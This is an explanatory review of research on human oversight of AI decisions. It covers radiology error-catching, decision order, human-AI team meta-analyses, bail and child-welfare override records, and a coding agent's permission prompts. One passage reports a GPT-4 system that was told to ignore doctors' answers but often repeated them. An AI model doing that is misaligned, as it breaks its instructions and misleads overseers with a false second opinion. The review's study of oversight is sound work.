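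When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct in 20% of cases, moderately experienced ones in 25% and very experienced ones in 46%. These catch rates are lower than those for heart sounds partly because the scale has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose a wrong one.

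These rates and the false overrides together show how hard it is for overseers to improve on a good machine. The very experienced radiologists wrongly overrode about 18% of the AI's correct suggestions, so by the break-even condition they would reduce total errors only if the AI erred more than 28% of the time. For the inexperienced group, that threshold is about 50%. This calculation counts a rating that is one step off as a full error, although that may make little difference to the patient.

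A later experiment points to one reason people miss these errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers found by radiologists fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked at those cancers less often and more briefly. If they never looked properly at the cancer, asking them to think harder about their final decision would have come too late.

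Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only seven when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm in the same scans. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. With so few readers at each level, one unusual person could change the result.

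People can also rely too little on a machine. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average because they underused its output. The combination worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads the team behind the study, therefore proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. This is a form of deferral and has the same weakness, that nobody reviews the AI's confident errors.

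### Which judgment should come first

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. The task simulated the use of software that assesses the risk of reoffending for prisons in Catalonia. Wrong advice made participants' judgments less accurate, particularly when it came before they had made up their minds.

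A 2026 trial found no such advantage in having people judge first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and criticized both. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote their own answers and then revised them.

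| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders may be due to chance, because Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores on these parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

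The quality of the advice probably explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. GPT-4 did better than the doctors on these cases, so early influence from it was usually an advantage. The Catalan simulation result concerns wrong advice, where early influence can only hurt. Suppose that seeing the machine's answer first reduces the share of its right answers that people wrongly change by 5 percentage points, but also reduces the share of its errors that they catch by 20 points. Showing the answer first then produces fewer errors overall if the machine errs less than 20% of the time, and more if it errs more often. An experiment with an accurate machine and one with a poor machine can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if people behave the same way in both.

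This does not explain the heart-sound experiment, in which the AI was always wrong in the last block and committing first still did not help. Committing first may protect people only if they trust their first answer enough to defend it. Those participants had no other information about the patient, had heard that the AI was 96% accurate and were becoming less sure of themselves. Someone with a second test or an earlier scan could use it to settle a disagreement instead of deferring to the machine.

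In the trial with GPT-4, the order also changed the AI's advice. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list then included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model had instructions to disregard the doctor's view but did not always do so. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little and may give the doctor false confidence. A safer design would have the machine complete its analysis without seeing the doctor's answer, then withhold the result until the doctor has committed to an answer.

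### When a team beats its better member

People with AI scored no higher than the AI alone in both the first block of the heart-sound experiment and the GPT-4 trial. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how common this is by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare different kinds of tasks.

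People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern. Both used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine.

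In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's output. The findings therefore apply mainly to this arrangement, which is also what many people mean by oversight. They are weaker evidence about dividing a task into parts, which only three of the experiments did according to a fixed plan. Combining people and machines reduced performance when people had to choose between set options. It tended to improve performance when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the average gain could have been due to chance.

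The comparison slightly favors working alone. When the two partners are about equally good, choosing the one that scored higher in the experiment also selects for luck, which raises the score the combination has to match. This matters less when one partner is clearly better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Both estimates are too uncertain to tell whether the loss has grown since 2024. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro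 and colleagues caution that these experiments may also have differed in other ways.

For the new analysis, AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage by hand and used a second AI system for a larger check. They call the manual check a sanity test, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. The broad result is easier to trust because the earlier, conventional analysis found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies.

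Medical reviews report similar results. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in JAMA that cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay predicts that doctors who check a superior AI will probably make its results worse. The review's finding does not establish this, because doctors can fail to improve on an AI's results without making them worse. Medical Economics notes that one of the essay's four authors heads an AI health company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians using language models and found that the combination outperformed the model alone in some comparisons but not in others.

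Some experiments find that people can improve on the results of a stronger machine. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy (2026)*, people who answered questions alone were right 55.5% of the time. When they worked with GPT-4o, they did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. A wrong answer from the model may still have contained a useful step or prompted a better idea. In most oversight, by contrast, the machine produces a finished output and the person accepts or rejects it.

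### Explanations as a remedy

Overseers might spot a machine's mistakes more easily if they could see why it gave an answer. RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammogram study, quotes Dratsch as suggesting that systems show the probability of each output and that users learn how the system reaches its answers. Experimental evidence for such measures is mixed.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, objected that earlier successes with explanations came from experiments in which the AI alone did better than either people alone or people working with the AI. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have improved their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants on three sets of tasks. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase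 the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

The explanations lowered both the catch rate and the false override rate. People demanded stronger evidence before they overrode the machine, but did not become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This may also account for an apparent conflict between later findings. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, while *AutoAnalysis* found that working with AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI explained its answers. If the AI performs better than the people using it, accepting more of its answers would produce that improvement even if they caught fewer errors.

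In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn how useful the explanations were. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

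When people received explanations but no feedback, the human-machine combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both, it did 0.30 better. The second estimate is based on only 24 results and is compatible with no gain. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between them may explain the gap. It is still plausible that feedback helps people use explanations. A radiologist who would otherwise have only the software's explanation to go by can learn from feedback that its confident explanations of thin bleeds are often wrong, and discount the next one.

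Feedback may work less well outside the laboratory, where errors are rarer. Nearly all the feedback would confirm that the machine was right, which could make overseers less suspicious, as constant feedback seems to do in visual search. An organization could instead train overseers on a set of cases with many errors, then send them regular reports on the kinds of cases where the machine has failed.

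People can also misread feedback. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors treated patients with an invented disease. An AI had predicted which patients would respond strongly to a treatment and which would respond weakly, but the treatment worked equally well in both groups. The doctors saw the results and still judged the treatment more effective for the patients the AI had called responsive. In a second experiment, they also failed to recognize that the treatment did nothing. They did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. Perhaps doctors would be more skeptical about a disease they knew.

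Language models can write fluent arguments for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked for ways to use this ability to help overseers. They gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and could question it freely. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers.

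Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The model gave three right answers for every wrong one, so a small loss of accuracy on the right answers could cancel a larger gain on the wrong ones. For example, a 4-point loss on the right answers would cancel a 12-point gain on the wrong ones. The method might still be worthwhile where missing an error is much worse than wrongly overriding a correct answer.

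In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching the web. Some also received guidance from the model on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people with a language model had outperformed the model alone. They concluded that these people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. As models learn more, fewer overseers will have this advantage.

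Explanations written by a model seem more promising in the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues. Their system set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and highlighted where it disagreed with the doctor. Doctors improved by 7 to 10 points, whereas an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring had found no significant gain from ordinary access to GPT-4. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Everett and colleagues also did not test their system without the critiques, so the trial cannot show how much the critiques contributed to the gain.

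Training people to be critical of AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

### Letting people adjust the machine

Organizations sometimes keep a person in the process because people are more willing to use a machine they can correct. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether this works and what drawbacks it has. In their online experiment, 292 people, most of them students, predicted how US high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. For each group of five students, participants could choose predictions from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate. Some had to accept the predictions, and others could change them.

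People chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change its predictions and 73% of the time when they could. Those who could make changes were also more confident in the results. However, their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentile ranks on average, compared with 17.4 for those who could not intervene, a small but statistically significant loss of accuracy.

Participants changed 63% of the predictions, but they changed those with the largest errors less often (60%) than the others (64%). When they did adjust a badly wrong prediction, they made a smaller change. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an emergency brake.

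This result may reflect the task more than human vigilance. Participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model. When a prediction was far off, the reason was probably often something missing from the profile, such as an illness on the day of the test. Participants could not have spotted those errors. An overseer with information that the model lacks, such as a teacher who knows the student, might have done better. Participants also never learned how accurate their changes were. Sele and Chugunova withheld this feedback because people who use predictions at work often wait a long time for the outcome.

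Greater uptake had no benefit in this experiment because the alternative to the model was just as accurate, but it could help where the alternative is worse. If letting people make changes reduces accuracy by 0.6 percentile ranks on average and brings 7% more decisions under the model's guidance, the two effects cancel out when the alternative is about 8.6 ranks less accurate than the model. An organization could also limit the size of the changes, which would preserve some sense of control while losing less accuracy.

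### Artificial error rates and stakes

Experimenters use machines that fail often so that each participant sees enough errors to measure how many they catch. If a machine erred 2% of the time, more than half of the participants would see no errors in a session of 30 cases, and measuring each person's catch rate on 20 errors would take about 1,000 cases per person. Error rates were raised to 30% for the later mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and to 50% over the whole heart-sound experiment.

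People behave differently in an experiment where the errors they are looking for are more common than in ordinary work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms that included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Without AI, they found a much larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised many more false alarms, apparently because they had become more suspicious. With AI, they found 7% fewer cancers, were better at clearing healthy women, and took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. Frequent machine errors could make overseers more suspicious in the same way, so an experiment may overstate how many errors they would catch in a workplace where the machine is nearly always right.

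Low stakes could have the opposite effect. Participants know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, and most receive the same payment however well they do. Real responsibility might make them check more thoroughly, but it might also make them reluctant to contradict a machine if they expect to be blamed for it. No experiment described here compared the same people's catch rates under real and simulated responsibility.

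Large trials in actual care avoid both problems. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support, so the reduced work does not seem to have led to more missed cancers.

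The results of that trial and the mammogram experiments are compatible. Wrong advice can mislead most of the radiologists who receive it and still do little harm overall if it is rare and the right advice helps. But the trial compared radiologists with and without AI, and had no group in which the AI worked alone. It shows that AI improved screening, but it did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

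Short experiments also miss changes that take months. In a study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance and few tracked patient outcomes. If skills do fade, a catch rate measured when a hospital introduces a system will overstate how well its staff can correct that system a few years later.

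## Records of overrides in hospitals, courts and child welfare

Records from hospitals, courts and child-welfare agencies cover tens of thousands of real decisions, many made by people who had worked with the machine for months or years. Their main weakness is that they often do not show whether an override was right.

### The selective labels problem

A decision often determines whether anyone can learn if it was correct. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later finds out whether they failed to appear or were arrested again, but if the judge detains them, nobody can find out what they would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where outcomes are known only for the cases that the decision-maker let through.

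Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants, including 70 whom both would release. The judge releases ten whom the algorithm would have detained, and detains ten whom it would have released. Twelve of the 70 commit misconduct, as do four of the ten whom only the judge released, so the judge's misconduct rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. The algorithm's rate depends on how many of the ten whom only the judge detained would have committed misconduct if released, which court records can't show. If two would have, the algorithm's rate would have been 17.5%, and the judge's overrides did harm. If six would have, its rate would have been 22.5%, and the overrides helped.

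Detained defendants may be riskier than released ones with the same risk score, because the judge may have detained them for something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike could therefore understate how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much depends on such assumptions. If anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants in their data would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

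Hospitals and child-welfare agencies have a milder form of the same problem. A patient whose scan the radiologist calls clear may never be scanned again, and social workers visit only the families that a hotline refers to them.

### Blood clots in the lungs

Hospitals can partly solve the problem because an expert can reread the scan. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, studied 32,501 scans that software had checked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). Radiologists disagreed with the software on about 2% of the scans, and chest specialists who reviewed these disagreements sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The specialists sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of the cases where only the software saw a clot and in 89.8% of those where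 only the radiologist did.

In *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, Carey reported from a conference in December 2024 that an earlier analysis of the same scans had found the radiologist right in only 545 of 708 disagreements, or 77%. Neither account explains why the figure later rose, but it evidently depends on how the specialists judged the difficult scans.

By either figure, the radiologists improved on the software's results. If they were right in 88.7% of disagreements, they corrected about 630 of the software's errors and introduced about 80, for a net reduction of about 550. If they were right in 77%, the net reduction was about 380. Errors that both made do not affect this difference, because they count equally against both. An overseer who is right in more than half of all disagreements therefore meets the break-even condition, as long as the question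 has only two answers and both kinds of error are equally harmful.

The catch rate can't be determined from this review, because it depends on errors that the radiologist and the software both made. The specialists reviewed the disagreements, but not the roughly 31,800 scans on which the two agreed. If all of those readings were right, the radiologists caught every one of the software's errors. If 2% were wrong, the radiologists missed about as many errors as they caught, for a catch rate of about 50%. Iversen also quotes a sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists who had seen the software's results, but that figure leaves out clots that both the radiologist and the software missed.

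The share of disagreements that a person wins also depends as much on the machine as on the person. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, software differed from the radiologists' reports in 546 of 650 examinations, and the reviewer agreed with the report in all but two. Those radiologists may have been no better than others, since software that is wrong so often is easy to beat. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* found the opposite for clot detection, where the radiologists' reports missed 60 of 717 patients with clots and the software missed 23. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites the Northwell result to support investing in experienced staff, but that result comes from one product in one hospital network.

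### How overriding changes with use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed clot detection for longer, analyzing 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced similar software in stages between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year after its introduction and 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly leveled off. When the software flagged no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

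The drop could mean that radiologists learned how reliable the flags were, or that they stopped checking them properly. The records fit both explanations because nobody established which flags were right. If 12 of every 100 flags were false, radiologists in the first year rejected at least 18 real clots per 100 flags, and later stopped doing so. If 30 were false, radiologists in the second year accepted at least 18 nonexistent clots per 100 flags. The share of scans with a clot diagnosis barely changed when the software arrived (10.1% before and 10.3% after), and neither did patients' death rates. That makes a large effect in either direction less likely, but small effects could cancel out.

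Radiologists also differed: even after five years, some rejected about half of the flags and others almost none. Part of this spread is probably chance, because the median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and the software flagged about 11% of scans, which works out to roughly seven flags a year.

Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, which gives a partial check. Where a radiologist had rejected the software's flag, radiologist and software both detected a clot on the second scan in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not detect, neither detected one on the second scan in 54% of cases. These percentages are consistent with only 26 patients in the first group and 48 in the second. Fewer than 4% of patients had a second scan, and doctors presumably rescanned those they were worried about. A second scan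 also cannot establish whether there was a clot on the first, because treatment may have dissolved a clot or a new one may have formed.

Patients' later health is just as hard to interpret. A Hoover Institution summary of research on such disagreements reports that heart and respiratory failure were more common when only the radiologist diagnosed a clot than when the radiologist rejected the software's flag. The radiologists may have found dangerous clots that the software missed. But their diagnoses may also have led to more aggressive treatment, or they may have seen clots that were not there in patients who were already sicker.

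### Fractures and lung cancer

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need the right answer for every case, including those on which the person and the machine agreed. For *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026) had a specialist determine the right answer for emergency X-rays from one hospital. In February 2024, radiologists there could choose to consult fracture-detection software. The study counted each fracture, and each examination without one, as a case.

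| Result for February 2024 | Software alone | Radiologists free to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per case | 94.1% | 93.4% |
| Fractures missed (of 567) | 37 | 57 |
| False alarms (of 576) | 31 | 19 |
| Accuracy per patient | 96.5% | 96.5% |

The software alone would have found 20 more fractures and raised 12 more false alarms. A hospital should prefer the radiologists' results only if it considers a false alarm more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed fracture. Most hospitals would probably consider a missed fracture worse. The gap disappears when results are judged only on whether each patient has any fracture, so many of the extra misses were in patients with another fracture that the radiologist did find.

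The records do not show which radiologists opened the software's results. Some of the 57 misses may be overrides, where the radiologist saw a correct mark and rejected it. Others may be cases in which nobody opened the results, and these call for a different remedy.

In the published counts, the software's 68 errors and the radiologists' 76 add up to exactly the 144 cases on which they disagreed. This implies that they were never wrong about the same case and that the radiologists' catch rate was 100%. It is more plausible that the specialist, who worked without clinical information, also overlooked some of the fractures that the software and the radiologists had both missed. The same calculation gives eight shared errors in the November sample, for which the radiologists did not have the software.

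When software and a radiologist both miss a cancer, no reviewer sees the error, but it can come to light later because the cancer keeps growing. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a randomized trial in five English hospital trusts. The trial found that moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue did not speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer. The software analyzed all 93,326 X-rays and disagreed with the radiology report on 28,261 of them.

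Experts reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements and found nothing that called for action in 81%. They recommended follow-up for the other 4,994 patients, including 672 referrals for suspected lung cancer. The trial's headline figure of 6,750 actionable cases appears to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. Most disagreements were therefore harmless, but the later cancer diagnoses show that some were not.

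| Software's reading | Radiologist's reading | Lung cancers | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The software called 55 X-rays of patients with cancer normal, and radiologists called 22 of the 55 abnormal, a catch rate of 40%. A review of only the disagreements would have left out the other 33, which both called normal, and put the catch rate at 100%. Radiologists also called 53 X-rays normal that the software had rightly marked as abnormal, so among patients with cancer they were right in fewer than a third of disagreements. The software did better in these cases partly because it marked a great many healthy lungs as abnormal. In the disputed X-rays, reviewers judged 11,284 of its findings in one category, patches of shadow on the lung, to be false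 alarms.

These rates are approximate. Some tumors may not have been visible on the X-ray, which would make both readers look worse than they were, and "abnormal" also covers findings unrelated to the cancer. But unlike in bail, the outcome did not depend entirely on the reader's decision, because patients with a normal report could still be diagnosed, though later.

### Child welfare: a fault in the risk score

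Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates, from public records, how likely the children are to be the subject of another report or to enter care. Some time later, the county discovered that a fault had produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, one that nobody planned but that lets researchers make a comparison they could not ethically set up. It worked as follows:

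1. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about a family, such as its past contact with child welfare. The software calculated a score from these inputs and showed it to the screener.
2. The screener decided whether to refer the family for investigation, using the call, the county's records and the score.
3. The researchers later recalculated each score from the corrected data.
4. They compared calls for which screeners had seen similar scores but the correct scores differed.

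Screeners did not simply follow the score, since they treated calls with similar displayed scores differently. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they referred almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Families whose correct score was high enough to trigger a special warning had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score the screener had seen, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

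Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They treated most of these calls much like those with accurate scores, except at the top of the scale. The highest scores came with a warning, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a case that had one. They referred 66% of all families with this warning and 57% of those who should not have had it, so they rejected 43% of the false warnings.

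The screeners referred about 45% of calls both before and after the tool's introduction, but afterwards their choices followed the correct scores more closely. They seem to have taken the scores into account without relying on them alone.

The corrected score is still only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove a decision right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what social workers found when they visited. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' judgment, but only for families they referred, because nobody knows what visits to the rest would have found (the problem of selective labels).

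The fault was also unusually easy to correct for, because screeners could look up the family's records, which still contained the information that the software had read as zero. They may not have noticed anything wrong with the score, and may simply have judged the family by its history, as they had done before 2016. The experiment shows that people can compensate for faulty inputs when they have the correct ones, which is easier than spotting a poor prediction made from accurate data.

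### Bail: most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk by adding up points for factors such as age and prior arrests, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

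A judge may override an algorithm because he or she disagrees with it about who is risky, or prefers to release more or fewer people in general. To separate the two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

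Because of selective labels, the algorithm's misconduct rate can't be observed directly: judges had detained some of the people it would release. The researchers got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random within a shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. For example, among defendants with scores below a certain cutoff, judges who release 90% might see misconduct in 16% of those they release, and judges who release 95% might see it in 17%. Extending that trend gives about 18% if a judge released the whole group, as the algorithm would. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

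On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably, so a court could not use the estimates to decide whose overrides to allow.

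The method depends on extending the trend correctly to a release rate of 100%. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and got similar results. The method also measures decisions only by missed court dates and new arrests, so judges who cared about something else could look unskilled. However, the law in this city allowed them to consider nothing else, and the results were similar for each type of misconduct separately.

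The better judges resembled the others in age, politics and years of experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. A court that monitored only override rates would therefore see no difference between them.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They set money bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to require treatment for addiction or mental illness. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve.

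### Racial disparities

Overrides can widen racial gaps even if the algorithm treats everyone alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the gap between Black and white defendants grew after judges began to use risk scores. It grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

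The Allegheny data show no such effect. After the score's introduction, screeners referred slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children for investigation. Among families whose correct score called for the special warning, referrals rose for both groups, a little more for white children, and did not vary with neighborhood poverty. So screeners did not apply the score more harshly to Black families. The score itself may still be unfair, because it relies on records of contact with public services, which some families have more of than others.

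In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice were less likely to be white than those they released on its advice. That alone does not establish bias, because the detained defendants also had more prior arrests and convictions. But in a survey of the judges, the weaker ones attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better ones attached far more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. The 10% of judges whose overrides were more accurate than the algorithm's recommendations were also fairer, so at least in this court, the overrides that reduced misconduct did not make treatment less equal.

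### What makes an override good

The bail study is the most direct test of whether overseers do better when they know something the machine does not. Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the facts the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so they must have drawn useful information from elsewhere, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that their additional information mostly added noise. Both groups received the same kind of report, with details such as the nature of the charges and a pretrial officer's warnings. Most judges made worse decisions with the additional information, so access to it was not enough to improve their decisions.

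In Allegheny the same explanation is plausible but untested. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the underlying records helped screeners, as did having learned the job before the score existed. They also suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault or discouraged screeners from checking the records themselves. All the screeners worked under much the same conditions, so the data cannot separate these possibilities. Comparing them with screeners hired after 2016 would show whether experience without the score matters.

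Looking more closely at the machine's evidence might also help. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered a flag. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of flags accepted 91% of them, while those who did it for 8% or 45% accepted only 81%. The 8% group may have been ignoring the software, and the 45% group may have been scrutinizing it. Nobody can tell which group's rejections were better without knowing the right answers.

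Pressure changes how often people override, but there is less evidence that it improves their choices. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when Kentucky judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, even though, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, the predictions of risk had not changed. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing the personal consequences of a decision, for example by reducing the blame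 a judge expects if a release goes wrong.

Feedback is the least tested explanation, and selective labels make it hard to provide. Judges may hear about a released defendant's new arrest, but they never learn that someone they detained would have caused no trouble. Their experience therefore gives them more reasons to be stricter than to be more lenient. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a software flag may not find out unless the patient comes back. Hospitals can correct this by having someone reread a random sample of scans, including those on which the radiologist and the software agreed, and sending the results to the radiologists. Courts can't do the same, because rereading a case doesn't reveal what a detained defendant would have done.

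## Operating data from supervised AI agents and driverless cars

Companies that run AI agents and driverless cars log the requests their machines send and the answers people give. These logs cover millions of interactions, but outsiders can rarely examine them. The published figures are mostly counts of interventions and seldom show which ones were right.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

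A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software, partly by running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default was to ask for approval before every file change and every shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. A request works like this:

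1. The user sets a task, such as fixing the checkout page of an online shop.
2. The agent chooses its next action, for instance a command that deletes old test files.
3. Claude Code compares the command with the user's permission rules. If a rule allows it, the command runs at once.
4. If no rule applies, the agent pauses and the user sees the proposed command.
5. The user approves it, rejects it, or approves it and tells Claude Code not to ask about such commands again.

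The text of a command does not always show what it will do. For example, a command that resets a project to its last saved version looks the same whether it discards nothing or a day's work. Anthropic now gives the automatic check that reviews such commands the project's current state, which a user reading only the command would not see.

### How often people approve and interrupt

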